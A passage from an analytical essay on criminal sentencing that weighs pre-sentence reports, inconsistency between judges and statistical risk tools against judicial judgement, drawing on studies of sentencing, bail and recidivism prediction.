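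In another case, the change probably hurt the offender. Patrick Swan (also a pseudonym) had pleaded guilty to carrying a knife, but told the report writer that it was a screwdriver he used for stealing. To avoid contradicting his plea, she referred only to an "offensive weapon" and added that he had not meant to hurt anyone. The judge thought the weapon did not fit ordinary drug-related theft, and Swan came to look like a violent addict.

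Tata thinks that such editing removes doubts that would otherwise trouble the court. When a defendant pleads guilty but denies guilt in conversation, judges and lawyers wonder whether the plea was voluntary. A consistent account lets judges punish with more confidence. It also saves time, since a judge who has read the report may tell the defence lawyer that no speech is needed.

The argument only partly undermines the case for reports. Tata accepts that they may also lead to leniency and empathy, especially where judges and defendants communicate more directly. Abolishing reports would not make guilty pleas any freer, and it would leave no record of Villiers's doubts. Report writers could instead quote the defendant's account, including its contradictions, and the judge could ask about it. That would take longer, and a defendant might receive a harsher sentence if the judge treated an honest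 denial as a lack of remorse.

### Race and remorse

*Racial Disparities in Official Assessments of Juvenile Offenders* (Bridges and Steen, 1998) examined 233 reports that probation officers wrote on young offenders in three counties of a western American state in 1990 and 1991. The officers more often attributed Black youths' crimes to bad attitudes and character, and white youths' crimes to their surroundings. A young person with a bad character seems likely to offend again, whereas a bad environment can change, so the officers saw Black youths as more dangerous and recommended harsher sentences for them.

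This is strong evidence against assuming that a narrative report is fairer than a score. The reports are more than 35 years old and concern juveniles in one state, so they don't show how large the difference is today, but nothing about a narrative format would prevent such a difference now. A points table at least gives the same points for the same recorded answer, even if biased policing affected the record.

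Gladue reports and race and culture assessments are partly a response to this problem, because they require the writer to look for causes in the offender's surroundings. Clients in British Columbia also said they told Gladue writers things they would never have told their probation officers. One risk is that a writer will assume a history of colonialism or racism explains the crime without finding out whether it does. In *R. v. Lawson* (2012) and *R. v. Florence* (2013), British Columbia judges criticised reports for containing unverified information and advocacy for the offender.

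Remorse is even harder to judge, because observers may disagree about whether an apology is sincere. Courts value remorse because a sorry offender seems less likely to repeat the crime, and Greberman and Berryessa (2025) accept that genuine remorse can indicate rehabilitation. Susan Bandes, a law professor, told WPR that most judges in one study believed they could recognise sincere remorse accurately, but she said nobody can do so from a defendant's face and body language in a courtroom. In a recent review that Rutgers summarised, Colleen Berryessa found that an offender's record, mental health, drug use and race can all affect whether judges see remorse.

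Some psychologists are more hopeful about detecting faked remorse. Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues analysed videotaped accounts of remorse and found that people who were faking it hesitated more and switched quickly between emotions, as PsyPost reported. These signs would be harder to use at a sentencing hearing, because a judge sees the defendant only once and can't replay a tape to study each expression, as researchers can. Fear can also make a sincere defendant hesitate.

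Mirko Bagaric and Kumar Amarasekara proposed in 2001 that courts stop considering remorse. That would remove a source of error, but might also give offenders less reason to make amends. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice made a similar point in its *Regulatory Impact Statement Amendments to the Sentencing Act 2002*, when it advised against a plan to limit repeated discounts for remorse. A judge could avoid most of the difficulty by relying on what the offender has done to make amends. If the young man has paid the builder for the tools, she can check the payment instead of judging his remorse from his expression.

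### Who gets a good report

A defendant's chance of having someone investigate his life depends heavily on where he lives and what he can pay. In Ontario, twelve Indigenous organisations employ about 40 Gladue writers. Manitoba has no publicly funded programme, and probation officers there take a four-day course and cover the same topics in their ordinary reports. In 2020, a Nunavut judge refused an Inuk offender a publicly funded report because the territory had no programme to pay for one. The judge also doubted that a writer from southern Canada would understand Inuit communities. Canadian courts must consider Gladue factors, but offenders do not have an absolute right to a full report in every jurisdiction.

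New Zealand's 2024 cut to sentencing report funding made a defendant's ability to pay more important. The New Zealand Law Society objected in *Access to justice impacted by proposed repeal of sentencing report funding* that defendants who could pay would have better representation than those on legal aid. The cut also affected ethnic groups unequally. Among offenders given the more serious kinds of sentence in 2021 and 2022, 14 percent of Māori had a section 27 report, compared with 7 percent of Europeans and others.

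Even generous programmes tend to leave out people accused of minor crimes. Ontario's normally cover cases in which the prosecutor wants more than 90 or 120 days in custody, and New Zealand's legal aid rarely paid for a report when a short sentence was likely. Delay is another obstacle. Of seven clients in British Columbia who gave up on a Gladue report after the society had approved it, four did so to avoid prolonging sentencing. For a man already in jail on a minor charge, waiting two months for a sympathetic report could add more time in custody than the report would save.

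Defenders of these reports can fairly answer that unequal access is a reason to fund more of them. The Gladue reports in British Columbia's pilot cost about C$2,337 each, which is not much if each saves even a few weeks of imprisonment. But a score costs far less and takes minutes. Virginia's officials can fill in the larceny form for every eligible defendant, even in the many felony cases that have no pre-sentence report.

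## Whether structured tools make sentences less arbitrary

The main argument for risk scores is that without them, a sentence may depend on who the judge is. A different judge might have put the young man who stole the power tools on probation. His lawyer complains that a formula ignores who he is, but the choice of judge has even less to do with him.

Defenders of scores often say that unaided judges are arbitrary. The word covers at least three different faults:

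- Inconsistency: courts reach different results in like cases. One judge gives the young man a year in jail when a colleague down the corridor would have sent him home.
- Irrelevance: a fact that should not matter changes the sentence, such as his accent or the judge's bad mood.
- Lack of reasons: the judge announces twelve months and does not explain why.

A court can have one of these faults without the others. If every judge in a state punished people more harshly for having the same accent, their sentences would be consistent but would depend on something irrelevant. A judge who gives no reasons may still choose the same sentence that all her colleagues would.

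A formula makes scores consistent. Two men with the same five answers on Virginia's larceny form get the same total in any county on any day. But a formula excludes irrelevant factors only if its questions are relevant. A defendant's accent can't affect the score on Virginia's form, but gender always counts. The form also does very little to give reasons for a sentence. Virginia publishes the points, so a young defendant can find out how much his age added to his total, but he can't learn from the table why a thief's age should affect whether he goes to prison.

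Even the gain in consistency depends on which cases are alike. The encyclopedia entry *Sentencing* reports that critics of judges' discretion also complain that offenders with very different crimes and characteristics receive identical sentences. The omission claim is partly a complaint of this kind, because the larceny form ignores the young man's job and daughter.

### One file, many judges

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, made inconsistent sentencing a national issue in the United States with his book *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973). Time magazine quoted his view that judges' nearly unchecked powers over sentences, including his own, were "terrifying and intolerable" in a society devoted to the rule of law. His evidence was mainly anecdotal, as Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues pointed out in *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), but he soon helped to organise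 a proper test.

For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent identical pre-sentence reports to 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Twenty of the reports came from real, fairly ordinary cases, with names and other identifying details changed. Each judge replied with the sentence he or she would have imposed.

| Type of offence | Most severe sentence | Median sentence | Least severe sentence |
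|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion or racketeering | 20 years and a $65,000 fine | 10 years and a $50,000 fine | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years and a $5,000 fine | 10 years | 5 years |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years | 3 years | 4 years' probation |
| Possession of narcotics | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year's probation |

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. The disagreement extended beyond a few unusual judges. When Partridge and Eldridge compared only the sixth most severe sentence with the sixth least severe, one included prison and the other did not in 12 cases.

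Nearly all the judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, and the researchers found no pattern that explained it. This makes the problem harder to fix, because a court could not solve it by asking its harshest judges to shorten all their sentences. Judges with long experience disagreed as much as the rest.

No one would serve these sentences, so the judges may have taken less care than usual, and a few gave sentences that would have been unlawful. This could have exaggerated the disagreement. But every judge read the same report, and in real cases two probation officers might describe similar offenders differently, which would add to the variation. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the results reasonably approximated what happened in court. They measured only inconsistency between judges, and deliberately set aside the effects of a judge's mood or prejudices.

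Clancy and colleagues ran a national version. Their interviewers visited federal judges in the autumn of 1979 and asked them to sentence offenders in 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud. Each case consisted of seven facts, such as the offender's age, record and role in the crime. The analysis covered 208 judges, whose average prison term was seven years. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021) that two judges picked at random differed by more than three and a half years on average. He also made the study a leading example in *Noise* (2021), written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein.

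In the same study, the facts of the cases accounted for 45 percent of the variation in prison terms, and differences between judges accounted for 44 percent. Of that 44 percent, 21 points arose because some judges were harsher overall, and 23 because judges reacted differently to particular facts, especially the type of crime and the offender's record.

Seven facts are far fewer than a real file contains, and Clancy and colleagues accepted that more information might have reduced the disagreement. But some of it probably came from the judges' different aims, which a fuller file wouldn't remove. The researchers asked the judges what each sentence was mainly for, and a majority named the same aim in only three of the 16 cases. A risk score can't settle that difference, because a judge who wants to deter other thieves and one who wants to reform this thief can accept the same forecast and still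 choose very different sentences.

A Polish examination overcomes the objection that judges don't try hard on invented cases, because the candidates' careers depended on the result. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, collected the answers of 232 candidates for judicial posts, who each had six and a half hours to read a file of more than 100 pages and sentence the same defendant for theft. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, reports that 54 percent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent immediate prison and 5 percent a fine. Some candidates imposed a fine of about the price of six Big Macs, while others imposed four months in prison.

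The Polish candidates were at the start of their careers, and sitting judges might agree more. But experience did not make the American judges of 1974 agree more, and the Polish candidates had the time, detail and motive that participants in earlier studies lacked.

### Gaps between judges in real cases

Studies of real sentences avoid the artificial setting, but the judges no longer all receive identical files. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, from a research centre that analyses American government records, therefore compares judges in the same federal courthouse. Federal courts generally assign criminal cases at random, so over many cases each judge in a courthouse should receive a similar mix.

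TRAC calculated each judge's median prison sentence and then, for each of 159 courthouses, the gap between the highest and lowest medians. Seven courthouses had no gap, and another 30 had one of six months or less. The gap was more than a year in 88 courthouses. It was more than five years in five, according to TRAC's 2021 summary of the results.

The gap between the most extreme judges in a courthouse is wider than the gap between two typical ones, and a judge with few cases may have an unusual median sentence by chance. So TRAC's figures don't measure how much an average defendant's sentence depends on which judge they are assigned. But the figures do make it hard to attribute the experiments' results merely to the use of imaginary defendants. They also show that judges in some courthouses largely agree while still deciding sentences themselves.

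### Bail hearings in Houston

Judges who differ this much might be deciding by whim, or each might be following their own rule. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, tested the second possibility on bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After an arrest for one of the more serious misdemeanours, a magistrate decides whether to release the person on a promise to return, called a personal bond, or to require money first. Bail differs from sentencing because no court has convicted the person, and the magistrate doesn't have to decide what punishment they deserve.

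The data covered 22,361 hearings before 21 magistrates from 2020 to 2025. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of the hearings. For each magistrate, the researchers searched by computer for decision trees, which here were chains of at most five yes-or-no questions about recorded facts, such as whether the defendant is over 24 or has an earlier warrant. They kept every tree that did almost as well as the best one.

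In about 18 percent of all cases, the decision didn't fit any of the magistrate's trees. The share ranged from 2 to 33 percent for individual magistrates. The researchers removed these cases and fitted a new tree to each magistrate's remaining ones. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85 percent of the decisions.

That result depends heavily on the removal. Before it, the best tree reached 85 percent for only four magistrates, and for one it reached only 61 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers allowed the later trees to be more complex. But discarding the decisions that no good tree can match raises the share of the remaining decisions that trees match. If a tree matched 85 percent of the remaining cases and none of the 18 percent removed, it would match about 70 percent of all cases.

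The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of the decisions they had removed and found three explanations. Some were recording errors, as when a magistrate had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond. Some depended on events in other counties, which the data did not include. In the rest, the magistrate had relied on case details that nobody had entered in the database.

Two men faced the same class of charge, assault on a family member. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old baby. The magistrate granted a personal bond to the first man and refused one to the second because of the difference in violence. Manchanda and colleagues describe all the removed cases as noise, but people hope an individualised decision will distinguish between these two men.

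Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in court, use a notation that makes the difficulty clear. They write the predictions of a formula and of a judge as

$$\hat{Y}_M = f(X), \qquad \hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$$

Here *X* stands for the recorded facts, *U* for unrecorded facts that only the judge can see, and *ε* for noise, such as tiredness. A decision that no tree can match may be due to *U* or to *ε*, and removing such decisions discards both kinds. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that magistrates behave much like simple formulas in the cases that recorded facts can explain. It can't establish that they ignore the individual, because it leaves out the cases in which they were most likely to have considered him.

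The magistrates' written reasons allowed the researchers to tell a meaningful exception from a clerical mistake. But a good reason in one case does not guarantee consistency, since the same magistrate might have overlooked the same fact a week later.

To test consistency, Manchanda and colleagues matched each sampled case with a similar one from the same magistrate and a similar one from a different magistrate. Similar cases had the same outcome 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate heard them, but only about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates did.

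The 76 percent figure is probably too high, because the researchers had already removed the decisions that broke a magistrate's own pattern. Two magistrates who each refused personal bond to 82.5 percent of defendants without reading the files would agree about 71 percent of the time, which is a more obvious benchmark for the 55 percent figure than a coin toss. Agreement below that level suggests that some magistrates were much more lenient than others, or that the matching gave extra weight to cases in which they granted personal bond. The magistrates also heard somewhat different mixes of cases. The gap between 76 and 55 percent is more informative than either figure alone, and it suggests that each of the 21 magistrates applied a different unwritten rule.

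Age was important in the rules of all 21 magistrates, but they used it differently. When the researchers ran one magistrate's cases through both that magistrate's trees and a colleague's, the two sets disagreed about 94 percent of the defendants aged 24 or under. For someone like the young man, which of those two magistrates heard his case could matter more than anything he had done. Race was among the 15 most important facts for 12 of the 21, though this doesn't show in which direction it counted. A magistrate could follow a rule that uses race with perfect consistency and still be deciding on something irrelevant.

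### A formula trained on judges

Risk scores address only one thing judges disagree about, which is how likely the offender is to reoffend. Chiao, who defends statistical evidence against the inference claim, proposes a more direct remedy for inconsistency in *Predicting Proportionality* (2018). An algorithm would use patterns in past cases and the sentences imposed to predict what a judge in the same jurisdiction would consider a proportionate sentence. The judge would see the prediction before deciding and could depart from it.

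Such an algorithm predicts judges' opinions rather than crimes, so the respect claim largely doesn't apply to it. The young man's judge would learn how other judges had punished similar thefts, and nobody would add to his sentence because men like him had stolen again. The proposal also doesn't require judges to agree first on what punishment is for.

Mirko Bagaric and Gabrielle Wolf had suggested writing a fixed weight for each aggravating or mitigating fact into the software. Thomsen's defence of automated sentencing would also allow this. Chiao wants to avoid assuming that a just sentence is the sum of such weights, because the importance of one fact can depend on the others. Having a small daughter may count in favour of a man who stole tools, but it would hardly help him if he had stolen from her. An algorithm trained on whole decisions could learn such combinations if they recur often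 enough.

Chiao also responds to people who say that no two cases are ever alike. If that were literally true, nobody could show that a court had punished a Black man more severely than a white man for the same crime, because showing bias requires comparing similar cases. Consistency doesn't require one correct sentence for each case. Guidance can leave judges a range of sentences and focus on excluding those that result from irrelevant facts.

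The proposal's weakness is that it measures proportionality by what judges already do. It would reduce the effect of individual judges' quirks but keep any prejudice they share. If judges across a state punished young men too harshly, the algorithm would predict harsh sentences for young men, and a lenient judge who consulted it might conclude that her own sentences were too light.

### The same mistake for everyone

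A risk formula can make a shared mistake too, and it will make it in every case. Kahneman defines bias as the average of a set of errors, and noise as their variability. A standard result in statistics connects the two:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Noise here is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the right sentence for the young man is 12 months, and three judges would give him 6, 12 and 18. Their errors average zero, so they have no bias, but their average squared error is 24. A formula that always gave 16 months would have no noise and a bias of 4 months, for an average squared error of 16. By this measure, the formula is better than the judges, even though one judge gives the right sentence and the formula never does. If the formula always gave 18 months, its average squared error would be 36 and the judges would be better.

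So some bias is worth accepting for the sake of consistency, but only up to a point. The calculation also assumes that there is a right sentence. A forecast can be checked against what happens, but judges who disagree about the aims of punishment won't agree on which sentence is right.

Uniform mistakes are easier to correct in one respect. Manchanda and colleagues point out that officials can fix a transparent formula, whereas appeal courts usually defer to a trial judge's decision. If Virginia's commission found that its form gave too many points for youth, it could change one number and every later defendant would benefit, but no comparable step would change the habits of several hundred judges.

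But someone has to notice a formula's mistake before it can be corrected. When judges differ, a lawyer can point to the lenient ones and ask why her client should fare worse, but if a formula treats every young thief too harshly, she has no similar defendant who was treated better to compare him with. Unless the commission regularly checks its forecasts against what people went on to do, an error can look like settled practice because it is applied consistently.

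### Formulas that disagree about the same person

The young man would get the same score in every Virginia court, but he might get a different one from another equally accurate formula. Suppose two formulas each classify 70 of 100 past offenders correctly as reoffenders or not. They will disagree about anyone whom only one of them misclassifies, which could be nobody if they make the same 30 mistakes, or 60 people if they have no mistakes in common. Even if they disagree about 60 people, their accuracy gives the state no reason to prefer either formula.

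In the Harris County study, the number of trees that did almost as well as the best one ranged from 7 to 1,188 per magistrate. Two good trees for the same magistrate could use different facts, such as the defendant's age in one and whether he had a medical condition in the other. The trees imitate magistrates and do not predict crime, so these numbers don't apply to instruments like Virginia's. But developers of those instruments also have to choose among formulas that fit their files about equally well, which is closely related to the reference class problem.

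Lawmakers often choose one reasonable rule from several. Setting the age of adulthood at 18 is no more obviously correct than setting it at 17 or 19, and people accept it because it is public and applies to everyone. A published risk formula has the same merits. But if the young man goes to prison under one formula and would have gone home under another that is equally accurate, "the formula put you in the higher-risk group" is a poor reason to give him. Developers could at least run the other formulas too and tell the judge when they give different results for a defendant. The young man's label would then come with a warning that it depended on the developer's choice of formula.

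### Who fills in the form

A formula treats the same answers the same way, but an official has to supply them. Every report in Partridge and Eldridge's experiment carried the signature of the same fictitious probation officer, but they noted in 1974 that officers in real courts may react differently to similar facts, which affects both what they write and what they recommend.

The questions on the larceny form leave little room for disagreement, because two officers should agree on a man's age and usually on his convictions. Questions about attitudes or friends leave much more. One officer may see a young man with a bad attitude where another sees a frightened one, and their different impressions will then produce different scores. The judge, who sees only the total, may not realise that it depends partly on an officer's impression.

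Records of plain facts can also be wrong. The Harris County data left out crimes in other counties, so two men with the same history could look different only because one had committed his crimes elsewhere. A risk score calculated from those records would have the same flaw. This kind of inconsistency is easier to fix than disagreement between judges, since better records and a second officer's check would catch much of it. But a formula guarantees equal treatment only if the forms match, and errors like this one can make them differ for people with the same history.

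### Advice that judges may ignore

Most of these tools are only advisory. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had modest effects, at most, on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. If judges mostly decide as they would have without the tools, the differences between judges remain.

An advisory tool can even make sentences depend more on the judge. Imagine two Virginia judges who both send every thief to prison. The state then introduces a form that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk defendants. One judge follows every such recommendation and the other ignores them all, so a low-risk thief's sentence now depends on which judge he gets. Virginia's judges do differ in how they use the form.

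Chiao notes that judges in some American states follow advisory sentencing guidelines about as closely as judges elsewhere follow binding ones, while other advisory guidelines have proved irrelevant. In Canada, according to research Chiao cites, efforts to give judges systematic information about sentencing failed because the judges were not interested. Whether advice reduces inconsistency seems to depend less on the quality of the tool than on whether judges see inconsistency as a problem. Many don't, since a judge rarely sees what her colleagues would have done with her cases.

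The American federal courts have tried both approaches. In 1984, Congress responded to critics such as Frankel by creating a commission to write binding guidelines, which took effect in 1987. In *This Week’s Citation Classic*, a 1986 look back at his book, Frankel expected the reform to be, at worst, a considerable improvement on "the chaos of judicial discretion". The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* in 2005.

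The US Sentencing Commission later compared judges within 30 cities and found that sentences for the same crime differed in length by as much as 63 percent, as VICE News' *Federal judges are giving out shorter sentences in 30 cities* reported. In most of the cities, a defendant's sentence had come to depend more on which judge he drew. Law360 pointed to Oklahoma City as one exception, where judges' sentences became more similar and shorter. The general trend still suggests that binding rules restrain judges more than advice does. Unlike a risk score, those rules set a range for the sentence itself.

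To get the full benefit of consistency, a legislature would therefore have to make its tool binding, and then facts missing from the form would no longer count at all. If Harris County had bound its magistrates to a rule that asked only about the charge and the defendant's record, the man who slammed the car door and the man who beat his wife and baby could have received the same bond.

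## Whether judges know things that improve on the formula

If a legislature made Virginia's larceny form binding, the forecasts behind sentences might get worse, depending on how well judges now use the facts the form leaves out. Part of the omission claim isn't about forecasting, since the young man's daughter may matter to his sentence even if she is irrelevant to his risk. But many people who make the claim also believe that a judge who has seen him and read about his life can predict better than a five-question form whether he will steal again, and researchers have tested that belief.

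### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of knowledge that improves on a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which mostly argued for formulas. Suppose an equation based on a professor's age, academic subject and introversion gives a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick with the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to show up much in anyone's data.

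Some facts about a defendant are like the broken leg. If a road accident after the theft had paralysed the young man, the judge could safely ignore the points for his age. She could easily verify the paralysis, and it would outweigh everything on the form in predicting whether he would rob another building site. Most of what lawyers tell a judge about a client is much weaker evidence, and some arithmetic shows how much difference it should make.

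Suppose 100 people have risk scores of 40 percent, and 40 of them will reoffend. Suppose also that half of the 60 who will not reoffend have some personal fact in their favour, such as a steady job, but only a quarter of the 40 reoffenders do. Then 40 people have the fact, and 10 of them, or 25 percent, will reoffend. If 45 percent of the reoffenders had the fact, the judge would learn very little from it.

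| | Will reoffend | Will not reoffend | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with this score | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| People with a fact half as common among reoffenders | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| People with a fact nine-tenths as common among reoffenders | 18 | 30 | 37.5% |

The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, works with odds:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{share of reoffenders with the fact}}{\text{share of others with the fact}}$$

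Here *p* is the risk before the judge learns the fact. At 40 percent, the odds are 40 to 60, or two-thirds. Halving them gives one-third, or a risk of 25 percent. For a broken leg, the last fraction is close to zero.

If the judge would send home anyone with a risk below 30 percent, only the stronger fact would keep the young man out of prison. It would take seven independent facts of the weaker kind to bring his risk below 25 percent, and facts about a person's life are seldom independent. A man with a steady job is also more likely to have a home and to stay sober, so a judge who gives all three full weight is partly counting the same thing three times. Similarly, a judge who gives a man of 45 credit because he seems to have calmed down may be giving him credit for his age, which is already part of his score.

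A judge who lowers her forecast for every defendant with a favourable characteristic, such as a steady job, should raise it for those without it. In the example, 30 of the 60 people without a steady job will reoffend, so their risk is 50 percent.

Judges hardly ever know these fractions. The young man's judge would have to guess whether two months in a warehouse job is half as common among thieves who steal again as among those who don't, or nine-tenths as common. Meehl suspected that people in her position see exceptions far too often. In a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he reported that clinicians who were free to make exceptions to a formula made more wrong changes than right ones.

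### How well the tools predict

There is plenty of room for judges to do better than the tools. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies that followed 597,665 people in total. In the 16 studies with more than 500 participants and no involvement from the tool's developers, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The LSI-R, tested in six of these studies, scored between 0.58 and 0.69. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment had the highest combined AUC, at 0.73, and no other tool's was above 0.66.

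Even these figures may overstate the tools' accuracy, because Fazel and colleagues judged that all but two of the 16 studies had a high risk of bias. Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99, the instrument for sexual offenders. In one, the tool predicted 190 reoffenders for every 100 the researchers found. In the other, it predicted 130, though that study was too small to rule out accurate calibration. The reviewers found no eligible study of Virginia's form for nonviolent offenders.

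An earlier review, which Fazel published in 2012, found that 41 percent of the people whom violence tools rated high risk went on to commit a violent offence, and that 91 percent of those rated low risk did not, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, a guide for forensic psychologists. The second figure is high partly because most people in these studies were not violent again. Someone who rated everybody low risk would also have been right most of the time.

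When a risk tool predicts poorly, a better forecast may be possible, but it doesn't follow that a judge can make one, because reoffending might be hard for anyone to predict.

### Formulas against professionals

*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) describes one of the first experiments on this question. In 1943, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the first-term grades of 162 university students. One was a formula that used only their rank at school and their score on an aptitude test. The other was the judgment of the university's counsellors, who had both of those facts, other test results and an interview with each student. The formula's predictions were slightly more accurate.

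Sarbin also found that the counsellors had given too much weight to school rank and the aptitude test and had made no systematic use of their extra information. Those two measures explained 31 percent of the variation in students' grades but 49 percent of the variation in the counsellors' predictions. This is a problem for the omission claim because it suggests that someone can collect a great deal of information about a person and still base the forecast on the few facts that a formula would have used.

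Later reviews mostly agreed with Sarbin. Palo Alto University cites a review from 2000 that covered 136 studies and found formulas about 10 percent more accurate than professionals on average. In a 2006 review, formulas were 13 percent more accurate overall and 17 percent more accurate at predicting violence or crime.

These reviews are weaker evidence than their size suggests. The psychologist Viljoen led a search of 15 databases that found nine systematic reviews comparing structured and unstructured assessments of risk. All nine favoured structured assessment, but Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues reported in 2021 that none had compared risk tools directly with unstructured judgement. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 percent had serious flaws. Many used a legal decision, such as whether to release someone, in place of a professional's forecast.

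Viljoen's team then ran a fairer test by collecting studies that did make the direct comparison, and published the results in 2025. Structured tools again predicted better than unstructured judgement, according to Palo Alto University. Someone who forms a view of the young man from a file and a conversation, with no fixed method, will probably forecast less accurately than a tool, even though the tool is only moderately accurate.

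### Structured professional judgement

Structured professional judgement, which psychologists developed in the 1990s, is a middle course between a formula and a free impression. The assessor works through a fixed list of risk factors supported by research, but does not add up points. The HCR-20, a widely used guide to the risk of violence, has 20 factors. The assessor rates whether each factor is present and then how much it matters for this person, and next explains why the person might become violent and in what circumstances. Finally, the assessor rates the overall risk, usually as low, moderate or high, and makes a plan for reducing it.

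If applied to theft, the method could take into account much of what the young man's lawyer wants the judge to hear, and it could produce the kind of assessment that the larceny form cannot. An assessor might conclude that he steals when he is out of work and spending time with certain friends, that his risk is moderate while he has his warehouse job, and that his probation officer should act quickly if he loses it.

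Laura Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies found that structured judgement predicted about as well as formulas did, particularly when researchers used the assessors' overall ratings instead of a sum of the items. This suggests that the assessors' judgement did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it.

Research on sexual offenders is less favourable to judgement. *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism in Online Versus Contact* reports that a meta-analysis of 118 studies, covering more than 45,000 offenders, found that formulas predicted best, structured judgement second best, and unstructured judgement worst. The same research examined overrides, in which an assessor adjusts a formula's score for the person. These adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate.

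A judge with a risk score is much more like an assessor who adjusts a number than one who works through a list. An assessor using the HCR-20 has to consider all 20 factors for everyone, including those that count against the assessor's first impression. Someone who overrides a score can do it for any reason, and is most likely to do it when a case provokes a strong reaction. This may explain why judgement seems harmful when people use it to adjust a score but harmless when they work through a list, though the studies also followed different kinds of offender.

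Better assessments do not necessarily prevent crime either. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* mentions the only randomised trial its authors knew of in 2019, which added a structured judgement tool to the routine care of psychiatric outpatients. Patients whose care included the tool did not differ from other patients in overall offending, and their violent offending was worse.

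### Why judges are hard to test

Clinicians in these studies often wrote down a forecast, but judges rarely do. Researchers therefore have to infer what a judge expected from what she decided, and they can check that expectation only for the people she released. If she imprisons the young man, nobody will learn whether he would have stolen again that year. Released men with the same record may be a poor guide to what he would have done, because she may have imprisoned him for something his record doesn't show, such as threatening the builder in the corridor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the selective label problem.

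A judge's sentences are also an unreliable guide to her predictions, because she has aims other than preventing reoffending. Suppose she imprisons an accountant who embezzled from a charity and is very unlikely to do it again. Her decision looks like a mistaken forecast, but she may have judged his risk correctly and imprisoned him because she thought he deserved it.

Both problems are smaller at bail hearings. In many places, the law lets bail judges consider only whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial, so punishment should not affect the decision. The outcome is usually known within months. Courts also often assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Researchers can therefore use the people lenient judges released to estimate how some of the people strict judges detained would have behaved.

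Bail decisions are easier for researchers to study, but they aren't an ideal test of individual attention, because hearings are short and judges seldom have anything like a full pre-sentence report. Poor forecasting at bail hearings is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a judge forecasts after spending an hour with a defendant's history.

### Bail in New York City

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published the most influential comparison in 2018. They trained a machine learning model on bail cases from New York City, where judges have to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, 2024). In simulations, the model could have reduced what the researchers called crime, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without changing the number of people detained, or reduced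 detention by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime.

The judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released people with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48 percent risk. Strict judges detained extra defendants from every level of risk, not just the highest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and detain low-risk people accused of serious ones.

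The researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, and it did better than the judges. The model reproduced their habits, including their excessive attention to the current charge, but it could not use a defendant's manner or anything else missing from the data. If the judges' use of unrecorded facts had improved their forecasts on balance, leaving those facts out should have made the model do worse than the judges.

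The judges might still have had another goal, such as keeping parents out of jail. To allow for this, Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test of whether any of a broad range of preferences, combined with accurate use of the available information, could have produced a judge's decisions. At least 20 percent of the New York judges made decisions that no such combination could have produced.

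That is a minimum, because the other judges' decisions were consistent with some reasonable set of aims but did not necessarily rest on good forecasts. Rambachan also found that letting an algorithm take over only the kinds of decision in which judges made systematic mistakes would be an improvement. Whether it should take over all their decisions depended on how one weighs detention against misconduct. This conclusion is more cautious than the one Kleinberg's simulations suggest, and it fits the broken-leg argument better because it allows that judges may add something in the remaining cases.

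### The judges who beat the algorithm

The New York studies compared judges with models that the judges never saw. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who had a score in front of them and could override it. The data covered 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants. Judges overrode more than half of those recommendations and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

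A judge may override an algorithm merely because she is more lenient than its designers, which does not mean she disagrees about who is risky. So the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

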